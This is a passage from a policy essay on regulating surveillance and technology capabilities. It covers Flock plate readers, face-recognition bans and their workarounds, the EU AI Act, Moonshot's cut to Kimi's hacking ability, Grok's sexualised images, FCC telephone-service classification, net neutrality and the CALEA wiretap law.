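Flock has tried to answer its critics by changing the platform. A company representative told Berkeley's council, "We could have and should have done many things better," and said that California agencies could no longer share data outside the state. In August 2026 Flock announced that it would keep data for 7 days instead of 30 and add controls against police misuse (McGreevy, 2026, *Flock Safety instituting new privacy measures in response to backlash*). Cities could also block outside searches tied to immigration, according to Fortune (2026). The ACLU replied that many of the changes fell short.

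The shorter limit shrinks the record of everyone's movements by about three quarters, but it can also hinder investigations. A family that discovers a burglary after a two-week holiday may find that the useful scans are gone. Flock can presumably lengthen the period again the same way, so a city that wants to keep the seven-day limit should write it into its contract.

### What a review of the whole platform would catch

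A city that reviewed its entire Flock system every year, instead of reviewing each tool when the police first asked for it, would probably have caught FreeForm's extension from vehicles to people and the conversion of plate readers into video cameras, neither of which depends on a new device. The annual review would also have covered the link between plate readers and drones, and a careful reader would have noticed the upgrade clause.

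A report might not have revealed the settings that let unapproved agencies search Mountain View's cameras. The police believed that only approved agencies could search them and would have written that in any report. Someone had to test the system to discover the error. The city had planned to review the pilot after a year, but slow installation delayed the review until May 2026, by which time the cameras were off. In their report to the council, the police concluded that a city should appoint a dedicated auditor before launching such a system and check every permission, log and configuration.

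Software that looks for unusual searches could help, but it has a similar weakness. In April 2026 Flock Safety (2026) launched a tool that flags patterns outside an agency's typical use. The statewide searches in Mountain View had been going on since the first camera went live, so the tool might not have flagged them.

A platform review would also do little about individual officers who misuse a feature the council has approved. Authorities around the country have accused at least 50 officers of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes, according to a Washington Post count cited by GBH. One of them, in New Bedford, Massachusetts, allegedly tracked a former partner. As in the hypothetical town, a use rule fits that problem better. But the rule would also have to cover what Lisa Femia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls "side door sharing", when an approved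 agency runs a search for an unapproved one and passes on the result.

San Diego shows that reviewing many tools together is different from assessing how they combine. In December 2025 its council approved 54 police technologies in one evening, including the Flock readers. On 16 November 2026 it voted to end the Flock contract (McWhinney, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*, 2026). The vote was unanimous, and several members changed their positions around the time the city learned that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim (NBC 7 San Diego, *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract*, 2026).

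### Leaving the vendor and keeping the cameras

Berkeley's board also warned of lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too expensive. Once officers build their work around one company's software, switching means retraining them, buying new hardware, rewriting policies and moving data. The company can then raise prices or refuse changes, so the board advised the city to bargain before signing.

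Many cities have nevertheless left. In March 2026 the board counted at least 42 jurisdictions that had ended or paused Flock contracts. By the end of August, Secure Justice had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped the company since 2021, 90 of them in August alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). These are still a small share of Flock's customers, since more than 6,000 agencies were using its plate readers in late 2025. Smalley's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reported that the state governments of Texas and Florida restricted the use of Flock around the same time. Some customers were still adding to their systems. Marina, California, approved a Flock drone and a mobile camera trailer in June 2026, according to Chalhoub's *Marina approves contract with Flock Safety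 for drone and camera trailer* (2026).

These departures suggest that cities may depend more on the capability than on the company. In Berkeley, councilmember Shoshana O'Keefe supported postponing the drones but would not consider giving up the automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), saying, "Taking away the ALPRs at this point would make our citizens less safe." *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* (Morano, 2026) reported that Fresno replaced its Flock readers in December 2026 with similar ones from Axon, another police technology company. A new vendor means a new contract and perhaps better terms, but Fresno's police can still search for plates, and Axon can add features too.

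Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, gave up the plate-reading capability itself. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reported that the city let its Flock contract expire in September 2026 and also turned down a smaller network of plate readers from Motorola.

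## Do bans on a single capability hold?

A ban is the simplest capability rule because nobody has to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each new tool. San Francisco and about twenty other US cities and counties have banned police from using face recognition, and the European Union has banned one form of it. The city bans seem to have kept police use far below the level elsewhere, although officers have asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Bans have worked less well against software that does a similar job by a different method and against capabilities built into general-purpose AI models.

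### What San Francisco banned

San Francisco's 2019 surveillance ordinance also bans city departments from obtaining, keeping or using face recognition, and from using information that comes from it. If the ban covered only the software, a detective could email photographs to someone who had it and use the results. The City and County of San Francisco (2019) defines face recognition as any automated or partly automated process that helps identify someone, or confirm who they are, "based on an individual's face".

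San Francisco's ban covered possession of face recognition as well as its use. Within months this caused a problem, because the city issued its staff Apple phones and tablets with face recognition that nobody could delete. The Board of Supervisors amended the ban in December 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *San Francisco Fine Tunes Facial Recognition Policy* (2019). A department may now own a device with built-in face recognition if the manufacturer installed the feature, the department needs the device for other reasons, nobody can delete the feature, and nobody uses it.

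Police equipment can qualify for a similar exception. If a vendor sold cameras only with face matching built in, the police could buy them after stating in writing that they weren't buying them for the face matching and that the cameras weren't available without it. The ordinance also calls for an approved surveillance policy. The city would then own cameras that can match faces and depend on officers not to use that feature. As more vendors build it in, the ban on having face recognition increasingly becomes a rule about using it.

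### Asking another police force

San Francisco's police department asked outside agencies for five face searches, according to *Addendum to the Inagural SFPD Annual Surveillance Report* (Scott and Steeves, 2023), a memo from its chief and a compliance manager to the city's technology committee. In May 2020 the department sent photographs from three violent crimes to a fusion centre, an office where police agencies share intelligence. In June 2021 it sent images of a stabbing suspect to a fusion centre and to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. An officer recognised the stabbing suspect after the department circulated ordinary alerts, and the police made an arrest.

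The department first trained its staff on the law in September 2020, 14 months after the ban took effect. In January 2021 it told every member in a bulletin that they could not use face recognition results from outside agencies, with very narrow exceptions. The stabbing requests came five months later.

The bulletin's reading of the law is probably right, though the current wording fits it awkwardly. The ordinance bars information from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and Daly City's computers do not belong to San Francisco. But the ordinance also excuses a department that receives results without asking for them, and that exception would have little purpose if officers were free to ask outsiders.

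Austin's police made more use of neighbouring forces. They recorded 13 requests for facial recognition searches to the police in Leander, a suburb with no ban, and some led to arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, which summarises a 2024 Washington Post investigation. A Leander officer ran several searches on his department's account with Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against photographs collected from the internet, and emailed most of the results to Austin. Clearview forbids police clients to share access to their accounts, but they can still export the results.

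Austin had barred information from face recognition as well as the software, so better drafting would not have stopped these searches. They were hard to detect because the evidence was in emails and another agency's records. Most US police departments don't have to report their use of face recognition, and few keep records of it, according to Fortune (2025). San Francisco's police later admitted six violations and blamed two officers for most of them. Biometric Update reported that Secure Justice, the group suing the department, says there were more. A statewide ban, such as Vermont's, leaves officers fewer neighbouring agencies to ask for searches, though it does not bind federal agencies.

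### Following a person without the face

San Francisco's ban would not cover the town's red-jacket search, because it looks for clothing rather than faces. Veritone, a video analytics company, sells a more powerful version called Track. Police can search recorded video by body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories, and the software then builds a timeline of one person's movements across different cameras. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police* (2025) reported 400 customers, including police departments and universities. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the idea came from asking how to help find criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces".

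Track is an imperfect substitute for face recognition. Face recognition can identify a stranger from a single photograph, whereas Track follows someone an officer has already picked out. It may also lose a man who takes off his coat. But police who trace him through a month of video may see him get into a car, and can then use the number plate to find his name. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that many people wear the same boots, coat and backpack all winter. He said that tracking such a person across many cameras is "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

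It is less clear whether police have used Track to get round a ban. MIT Technology Review could not tell whether any agency had adopted it where face recognition was illegal. The evidence so far shows that the definition has a gap, which The Marshall Project (2025) says lets the tool escape most laws, and that the company designed Track to fit that gap.

A city can widen the definition. A draft for Austin's council defined surveillance technology to include any surveillance system that analyses data "for the purpose of monitoring persons or locations in public spaces" (City of Austin, 2026). That would cover Track, but it might also cover a camera that counts visitors to a park, and an outright ban that broad would be hard to defend. San Francisco avoids this problem by requiring a review for surveillance technology, which it defines broadly, and banning face recognition, which it defines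 narrowly.

### The EU's line between live and recorded footage

The EU's AI Act prohibits police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in places open to the public. Remote means that the person takes no active part, as when a camera films a crowd. Identification means comparing people's faces, or other features such as the way they walk, with a database. Real-time means that the filming, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay.

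The Act allows live searches for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must first pass a law permitting these searches. Its police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, and they can search only for specific people. In an emergency they can start at once and request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

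The ban doesn't cover the same search on recorded footage. The Act lists that as a high-risk use, which brings duties. Police must get approval within 48 hours of using it, except to make a first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. They can't run untargeted searches with no connection to an offence.

Suppose a thief runs out of a shop with a stolen coat. If the police spend that afternoon comparing every face that passes the railway station's cameras with the thief's picture, they break the ban, because shoplifting is not a listed crime. If an officer takes the shop's recording the next morning and compares the thief's face with a police database, the ban doesn't apply and the Act doesn't require anyone's approval. The police could use the same software for both searches.

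The Act counts short delays as real time so that nobody can avoid the ban by holding back the video for a minute. But it sets no limit in minutes, so a search stops counting as real time at some undefined point between a minute's delay and a day's.

Live searches may warrant stricter rules because police can stop someone on the spot after a match, with little time to check for a mistake, and because people who expect to be identified may stay away from a protest. However, searching recorded footage can reveal more. A live match gives the police a woman's current location, while a search of a month's footage could show them where she went every day.

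The EU ban also differs from San Francisco's in what it prohibits. It applies to using the system, so police may own software capable of live matching, and it applies only to police work in public places. It names a capability but in other respects resembles a use-based rule. The two bans therefore treat similar acts differently:

| What the police do | San Francisco's ban | The EU's ban |
|---|---|---|
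| Match the faces in a crowd live | Banned | Banned, with exceptions |
| Match a face in yesterday's footage | Banned | Not covered, but high-risk |
| Follow a man by his coat and build | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Unlock a work phone with a face | Banned | Not covered |

### Cutting hacking out of a general model

A police department can choose not to install face recognition software, but a general-purpose AI model has no separate hacking component for its developer to leave out. Training stores all of the model's abilities together in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to weaken one ability by removing the training material behind it.

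Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. It removed the security material from both stages, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

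The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to exploit the flaw well enough to run any code on the target with the usual defences switched on. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

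Without the cuts, the additional training therefore added about 57 points. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or a sixth, and doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which would make the model somewhat less reliable for an attacker.

Much of the remaining skill probably comes from ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, find where it misbehaves, write a program that triggers the fault and revise that program until it works. It does nearly the same things when it fixes a bug. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training the model jointly across hundreds of domains, with gains in every one. Reducing that skill further might have required removing material that also makes the model a good programmer, one of its main selling points.

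Moonshot defended the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with what attackers could already get. It said the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and by its count a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. It also said that an open model helps people who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review. But an attacker who downloads a model can keep it for good and try to restore the missing skill with further training. The UK's AI Security Institute called the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

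A legislator who wanted to ban models that can hack would have to pick a test and a cutoff score, because hacking ability is a matter of degree. Both versions of K3.1 Pro can hack, and one is a little better at it, whereas a camera system either compares faces or doesn't. The ban would also need updating as ordinary coding models got better at the test.

### Grok's images of real people

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also leave an ability in the model and block requests for it. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X could have its AI chatbot, Grok, produce sexualised versions of photographs of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated at least 23,000 sexual images of children. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people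 for most of 2025, so the ability may have been easier to restrict than Kimi's hacking.

Regulators first turned to laws aimed at the platform. The European Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its own investigation of X, which could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X replied that it would punish people who used Grok to make illegal content, which treated the problem as one of how people used the tool.

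The Digital Services Act should have covered an upgrade like Grok, since the duty to assess risks applies to the whole service. But none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok, and they classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because every version of it is either part of X or a related system. The platform rule had the right scope on paper, but X initially decided what counted as part of its platform. The Commission's investigation was still unresolved in December 2026.

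The EU then banned the capability itself. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers both selling and using such a system, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

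Almost any good image generator could produce such pictures unless its developer prevented it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers therefore need adequate technical safeguards, such as tools that detect abuse. For a general-purpose system, the ban works as a duty to take precautions, and regulators will have to decide how many failures make a provider's safeguards inadequate.

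Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another prohibition when it could have enforced its existing rules more vigorously. That criticism is fair in X's case, but the Digital Services Act's risk duties apply only to the largest platforms. A website that only undresses people in photographs is unlikely to have 45 million European users, and the new ban covers it at any size. How much this wider coverage matters will depend on enforcement. Nine of the ten most popular such sites were still accessible in the EU as the ban came into force, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It was too early to judge the ban, but a regulator has far less control over the owner of a foreign website than a city has over its own police.

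### Evidence that bans reduce use

San Francisco's ban on face recognition took little work to apply. It took effect in July 2019 without an impact report, hearing or vote for each product, whereas the city's reviews of older police tools were still unfinished years later. Violations were also easy to judge, because once investigators knew that someone had asked Daly City for a face search, they didn't have to decide whether the case was serious enough to justify the search.

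The best sign that city bans reduce use is a comparison with Miami, where police ran 2,500 face searches in four years, according to Biometric Update. San Francisco's police have admitted to six, and Austin's recorded 13. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, has said that "police are using it but not saying they are using it", so the true numbers may be higher. But even if San Francisco's police ran 20 times as many searches as they admitted, the total would be 120, about a twentieth of Miami's. The cities differ in other ways, so San Francisco might have used the technology less than Miami even without a ban.

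New York allows police to use face recognition, but a law passed by the New York City Council (2025) requires the department to publish its rules and an annual audit. The audit must show how many searches officers requested, how many produced possible matches and how many concerned particular crimes, such as murder or car theft. Residents should therefore get better figures than people in a city with a ban, where most of the evidence has come from police admissions and journalists. They will also be subject to many more searches than people in such a city if New York's police use the technology as often as Miami's do.

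Bans can also disappear when politics changes. Fortune reported that Virginia and New Orleans have both reversed theirs. San Francisco's has survived Proposition E, which exempts police drones and public cameras from the surveillance ordinance that contains the ban. A court would probably find that the police still can't add face recognition to those devices, because the ban begins with the words "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter".

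## How did telephone law deal with new services on an old network?

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, kept tight control of the network and left most new services on it alone. The rule it adopted in 1980 probably helped the early internet, because anyone could sell an online service without asking the FCC or the telephone company for permission. But this approach required deciding where the network stopped and the services began, and for home internet access the official answer changed four times between 2015 and 2025.

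### Connecting an outside device

The Carterfone, which a Dallas company began making in 1959, let a person on a telephone talk to someone on a two-way radio. A radio operator placed the telephone's handset on a cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the caller spoke. AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephone network, told its customers not to use the Carterfone. Its tariff, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, banned every attachment the telephone company had not supplied.

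AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The official who heard the evidence found the Carterfone harmless but would have kept the general ban to protect the network. The commissioners instead threw out the ban in the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) because it covered "harmless as well as harmful devices". Telephone companies could still set technical standards and bar equipment that caused damage. If they later raised the standards, the owner of an outdated device would have to rebuild it or stop using it.

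After this decision, an inventor no longer needed the telephone company's permission to connect something new, and the company had to show harm to keep it off the network. Cybertelecom (2016) credits the change with opening the network to modems, fax machines and answering machines. But AT&T's replacement tariff, which took effect in January 1969, allowed outside equipment only through "protective connecting arrangements", and History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969* describes years of effort before modem makers could compete freely.

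### Why computing over telephone lines was a problem

Early computers were so large and expensive that people had to travel to them. In the 1960s, companies began using them over telephone lines (Blevins, 2016, *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”*). Banks leased out idle computer time, stockbrokers looked up prices, and airlines processed reservations.

Telephone companies were common carriers, so they had to serve everyone on equal terms at reasonable rates. Computer companies were not regulated this way. It was unclear which rules should apply to a firm that sold computing over a telephone line, or to a telephone company that started selling computing.

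Independent computer firms worried most about telephone companies entering their market. Suppose a telephone company bought a $1 million computer and used half its time to switch calls and half to process other companies' payrolls. If it charged $900,000 of the cost to the telephone business, telephone customers, who had no other supplier, would pay for most of the computer through their rates. The company could then undercut any independent payroll firm that had to pay for its own computer.

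In 1966, the FCC opened the first of three inquiries now known as the Computer Inquiries. Bernard Strassburg, who ran its telephone bureau, had realised that customers would want to connect computers in ways AT&T would resist, according to History of Computer Communications. The final order, in 1971, divided services into "communications", which the FCC regulated, and "data processing", which it did not. For hybrid services, which combined the two, the FCC would decide case by case which was the primary purpose.

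Telephone companies with revenues above $1 million could sell data processing only through a separate company with its own equipment, accounts and directors. AT&T could not sell it at all, because a 1956 antitrust settlement limited it to communications. How regulators classified a hybrid service could therefore determine whether the country's largest telephone company was allowed to offer it.

The primary-purpose test could have odd results. According to a passage quoted by History of Computer Communications, the Defense Department's research network, a forerunner of the internet, would have had to operate as a common carrier if anyone had sold access to the public. The test was also based on the assumption that computing happened in a central machine at the far end of the line. After Intel introduced the microprocessor in the early 1970s, the terminal on a customer's desk could do some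 of the computing, and the telephone company's own switches were becoming computers too.

### Basic and enhanced services

The FCC started again in 1976. Its first proposal had three categories of service, and the agency later admitted that commenters had criticised every element of it. The final order, in 1980, had two categories. Basic services move a customer's information from one place to another without changing it, and enhanced services do anything more.

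Officials no longer had to weigh how much of a service was computing, because any amount of computing made a service enhanced. The D.C. Circuit (1982), a federal appeals court, reviewed the order in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission*. It explained that the FCC had given up sorting services by the kind of processing involved because the technologies had become too intertwined for an "enduring line of demarcation".

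Each category came with different duties:

- Telephone companies had to offer basic services to all customers on equal terms.
- Anyone could sell enhanced services without common-carrier regulation, though the FCC kept some power to step in later.
- A telephone company that sold enhanced services over its own lines had to sell the plain transmission to competitors on the same terms.
- AT&T and GTE, the two largest companies, had to sell enhanced services through a separate company. The FCC soon dropped this requirement for GTE.
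- Telephones, modems and other customer equipment left regulation altogether.

An independent payroll firm could rent a line for the same price AT&T's subsidiary paid. The FCC did not need to examine the payroll software or anything else the firm might invent.

An engineer who helped word the order recalls in Marcus Spectrum's *Net neutrality* that a colleague's draft began "with an air of finality we now decide". The engineer pointed out that the first inquiry had failed because of technology nobody had anticipated.

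### Services that did a little of both

Voicemail fitted the new categories fairly well. A telephone call was basic because it passed straight through the network. Voicemail was enhanced because the customer interacted with stored information, retrieving messages held in a computer. The customer's telephone service stayed basic, so one line could carry both a regulated service and an unregulated one.

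Protocol conversion was harder to classify. Two computers that use different formats can exchange data only if something translates between them, and the network can do this. The service counted as enhanced because the network changes the message's form, even though the message keeps its meaning, as it does in plain transmission.

One option the FCC considered in its third inquiry, in the 1980s, was to keep protocol conversion in the enhanced category but let telephone companies, under safeguards, integrate it with basic service and market the two together. By 1990 the FCC had approved plans for AT&T to offer protocol conversion and some enhanced voice services integrated with basic service (FCC, 1990). The agency left protocol conversion in the enhanced category, though the service fit poorly there, and eased the duties that came with the category.

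In a similar Canadian dispute, Bell Canada told the telecommunications regulator, the CRTC (1985), that some of its data services should count as basic because customers did not have to use the enhanced features. It wanted the CRTC to classify services by their primary function, a test close to the one the FCC had abandoned. The disagreement was partly about whether to classify a service by what it can do or by what customers do with it.

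Companies also had a reason to add a little computing to their telephone services. AT&T sold prepaid calling cards that played an advertisement before connecting the call, and argued that the advertisement made the cards an enhanced service, exempt from some fees. The FCC rejected the argument in 2005.

### Did the split help the internet grow?

In the late 1990s, more than 90% of households with internet access used dial-up, in which a modem calls an internet provider over an ordinary telephone line. The providers typically owned no telecommunications lines, but they could start a business because customers were free to attach modems, telephone companies had to connect the calls, and the FCC did not regulate what the providers sold. The FCC had also decided in the late 1980s to keep exempting enhanced services from the access charges for interstate use of local telephone networks.

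Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission’s Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the FCC certainly contributed to the internet's success. Scholars disagree about which part of the FCC's policy deserves the credit. Oxman (1999), in an FCC working paper, emphasised the decision not to regulate data services, while others emphasise the rules that stopped telephone companies from favouring their own services.

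Blevins thinks both camps give the Computer Inquiries too much credit. Data services grew in the 1960s and 1970s, before the FCC's 1980 order. In Blevins's account, less famous decisions did more, including those that let customers attach equipment, share and resell lines, and buy from new competitors. The inquiries helped mainly by collecting thousands of pages of complaints about the telephone companies, which the FCC then used in those other cases.

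The dates support Blevins on the early data industry. They are weaker evidence about dial-up, which reached most of its customers after 1980 and depended on telephone companies carrying calls to firms that competed with them. The rules' exact contribution is hard to measure because we can't observe the 1990s without them. But regulation of the network plays a large role in both accounts.

The Free State Foundation (2009), a think tank that favours light regulation, argued that broadband companies no longer had the market power that had worried the FCC during the inquiries. If so, the case for regulating the physical network is weaker. Blevins, responding to deregulators in general, argues that they overlook the original policy's assumption that the government would go on regulating that network extensively.

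### Broadband joins the line and the service

Congress put the FCC's distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996 under new names. Basic service became "telecommunications", the transmission of information the user chooses, without changing its form or content. Enhanced service became "information service", the offering of a "capability" to acquire, store, process or retrieve information, among other things. The Act treats a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a telecommunications service.

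According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), the Act also removed antitrust restrictions that had limited AT&T and the regional telephone companies for 40 years. This made it easier for one company to sell both the line and the services on it. Dial-up had been easy to classify partly because different companies usually sold the line and the service.

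In 1998 the FCC treated internet access as an information service but classified DSL, a faster way of sending data over telephone lines, as telecommunications. The DSL classification covered only the connection between a home and an internet provider. Cable companies then began selling the connection and internet access together. In 2002 the FCC ruled that this was a single information service, so cable companies did not have to act as common carriers.

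The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in the Brand X case of 2005. Everybody agreed that cable companies used transmission, but they disputed whether the companies "offered" it to customers or only used it to deliver something else. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, compared the majority's view to a pizzeria's claim that it doesn't offer delivery, even though it brings pizzas to people's homes. The majority found the word "offer" ambiguous. Under Chevron deference, courts at the time had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so the FCC's reading stood.

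### Net neutrality

The classification became a national political issue because of net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should not block or slow websites and applications for commercial reasons. A cable company that also sells television might want to slow a rival's video service. In 2008 the FCC issued an order against Comcast, a cable company, for secretly slowing file-sharing programs. An appeals court overturned that order in 2010. In 2014 the same court struck down general net neutrality rules because the FCC could impose them only on common carriers.

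The FCC therefore had to change the classification that triggered a whole set of duties in order to impose one of them. It reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2018 under a new administration, and restored the classification in 2024. The FCC then waived most of the common-carrier rules that the 2024 order triggered, such as rate regulation, because it considered them unnecessary. The courts upheld both the 2015 and 2018 decisions under Chevron, although the two contradicted each other.

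The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in June 2024, so judges had to find the best reading of the law themselves. On 2 January 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 order in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). The court focused on the word "capability". It reasoned that a broadband company offers the capability to retrieve information because its customers can retrieve a film from Netflix, even though Netflix stores the film.

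The FCC objected that this would make ordinary telephone service an information service too, because callers learn things from their friends. The court answered that "information" in the Act means knowledge recorded in some form, whereas a telephone company only transmits what a speaker says. The FCC then pointed to voicemail, which is recorded. The court replied that voicemail may be an information service, but it is an extra that does not change the category of the telephone service it comes with.

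The court's answer on voicemail follows the FCC's view from 1980 and 1998, but its reading of "capability" leaves a difficulty. Someone with a modem can also retrieve stored files over an ordinary telephone line, which remains a telecommunications service. The court distinguishes the two services by asking what the company's core product is, a kind of judgement the FCC had tried to avoid since 1980.

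Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185* reports that the full appeals court refused to rehear the case in March 2025. That August, public interest groups called the ruling "spectacularly wrong" but decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review it. Unless Congress changes the Act or another court disagrees, a future FCC cannot reclassify broadband.

The dispute then moved to the states, whose own net neutrality laws remained in effect (Broadband Breakfast, *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*). In 2026 California agreed to accept $1.8 billion of federal broadband money but said it could still enforce its law (Law360, *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*). The new classification could also make it harder for the FCC to protect broadband companies from local rules. When one company asked the FCC to override a Minneapolis suburb in a franchise dispute, the suburb said the FCC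 should refuse because broadband is not a telecommunications service (Law360, *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*). A cable industry group insists that the FCC can still stop states from regulating broadband prices (Law360, *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*).

### One service under eight regimes

Suppose a telephone company sells a household an always-on data line and internet access as one monthly package. Its legal status would have depended on the year:

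| Year | Question | Status of the package |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Is its primary purpose communications or data processing? | Unclear; the FCC would decide case by case |
| 1980 | Does it do more than transmit? | Internet access unregulated; the company must sell the line underneath to rivals on equal terms |
| 1998 | Is it telecommunications or an information service? | Line regulated, access unregulated; the FCC had not ruled on the combination |
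| 2005 | Is it a single integrated service? | Information service |
| 2015 | Do customers mainly buy transmission? | Telecommunications service |
| 2018 | Does it offer a capability to use information? | Information service |
| 2024 | Do customers mainly buy transmission? | Telecommunications service, but a court suspended the order |
| 2025 | Does it let customers retrieve stored information? | Information service |

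The technology in Flock's cameras changed while the city's approval stayed the same, but here the household could have kept the same service from 2015 to 2025 while the service's legal category changed four times. Companies had to plan for two very different sets of duties, and which set applied depended partly on who had won the last presidential election.

Parts of the line were stable, though. Ordinary telephone calls have stayed on the regulated side since 1980, and in the 2025 case both sides agreed that companies such as Netflix and Google provide information services. They disagreed about the service in between, broadband internet access, which could control access to everything else.

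### Regulating by layer

Some scholars thought the categories themselves were the mistake. In *A Layered Model for Internet Policy* (Werbach, 2002), Kevin Werbach, who had worked at the FCC, proposed that regulators divide the internet into layers and apply a different policy to each. From the bottom up, the layers are the physical network, the systems that address and route data, applications, and content. When someone watches a film online, the cable, the routing, the video app and the film each belong to a different layer. Regulators would focus less on prices and more on whether companies kept the connections between layers open.

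The 1980 order already resembled a layered law, since it regulated transmission and left whatever ran on top unregulated. But a layered law would largely avoid the Brand X question, because the cable company's wire would stay in the physical layer even if the company sold it only as part of a package. According to Cox's critical essay *MCI's Layered Approach*, MCI, a long-distance telephone company, drafted legislation along these lines. *The Layers Principle* extends the idea to other kinds of law, arguing that governments should not interfere with the separation between layers. On that view, a government that objects to a website should not order network operators to block its address.

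Congress has not adopted the model, and real networks do not divide neatly into layers. *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy* lists developments that are hard to fit into the model, including Wi-Fi routers, wireless broadband and security systems inside the network. A network that blocks malicious software may have to inspect the data it carries as well as route it. Regulators would have to decide which layer's rules apply to that inspection, much as the FCC had to decide how to classify protocol conversion. They would still have to decide how strictly to regulate the physical layer, which depends on how much competition broadband companies face.

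## What happens when the law requires every network to support one capability?

The laws described so far try to control the capabilities a platform gains, but governments sometimes regulate a platform to stop it from losing one. The capability is usually lawful access, the ability of authorities with legal authorisation to obtain communications from a network or service. A US law of 1994 has kept wiretaps working as calls moved from copper wires to the internet, though it doesn't cover calls that stay inside an encrypted app. Britain has gone further with an order that appears to require Apple to keep its access to customers' data.

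### The 1994 wiretap law

On the old telephone network, police could listen to a suspect's calls by tapping the copper wire that ran to the suspect's house. Digital systems mix many people's calls together, so police need the telephone company to separate the suspect's calls from the rest. The FBI complained to Congress about this in the early 1990s, and in October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA).

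CALEA did not change when the police may listen to someone. They still need a court order or other legal authorisation. The Act instead requires telecommunications carriers to build networks on which a wiretap will work once the police have that authorisation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a carrier must be able to:

- isolate one customer's communications from everyone else's
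- isolate the information that identifies calls, such as the numbers dialled
- deliver both to the police
- do all this without alerting the customer or compromising other people's privacy

The government could pay to make equipment ready for wiretaps if carriers had installed it by January 1995. Carriers had to pay to adapt anything newer, including equipment they installed to upgrade their networks.

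Congress meant to preserve a capability the police already had, but the police and the industry disagreed about what that capability included. Equipment makers adopted a technical standard in December 1997. The FBI thought it was inadequate and asked for eleven more features, such as hearing the people on hold during a suspect's conference call. The FCC eventually required six. Privacy groups thought the standard already went too far, because it gave police the location of the mobile mast nearest a caller at the start and end of each call. Police could not learn from a tap on a copper wire where someone went after leaving the house. Partly because of these disputes, the deadline for carriers slipped from October 1998 to June 2002.

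### When a new service replaces the telephone

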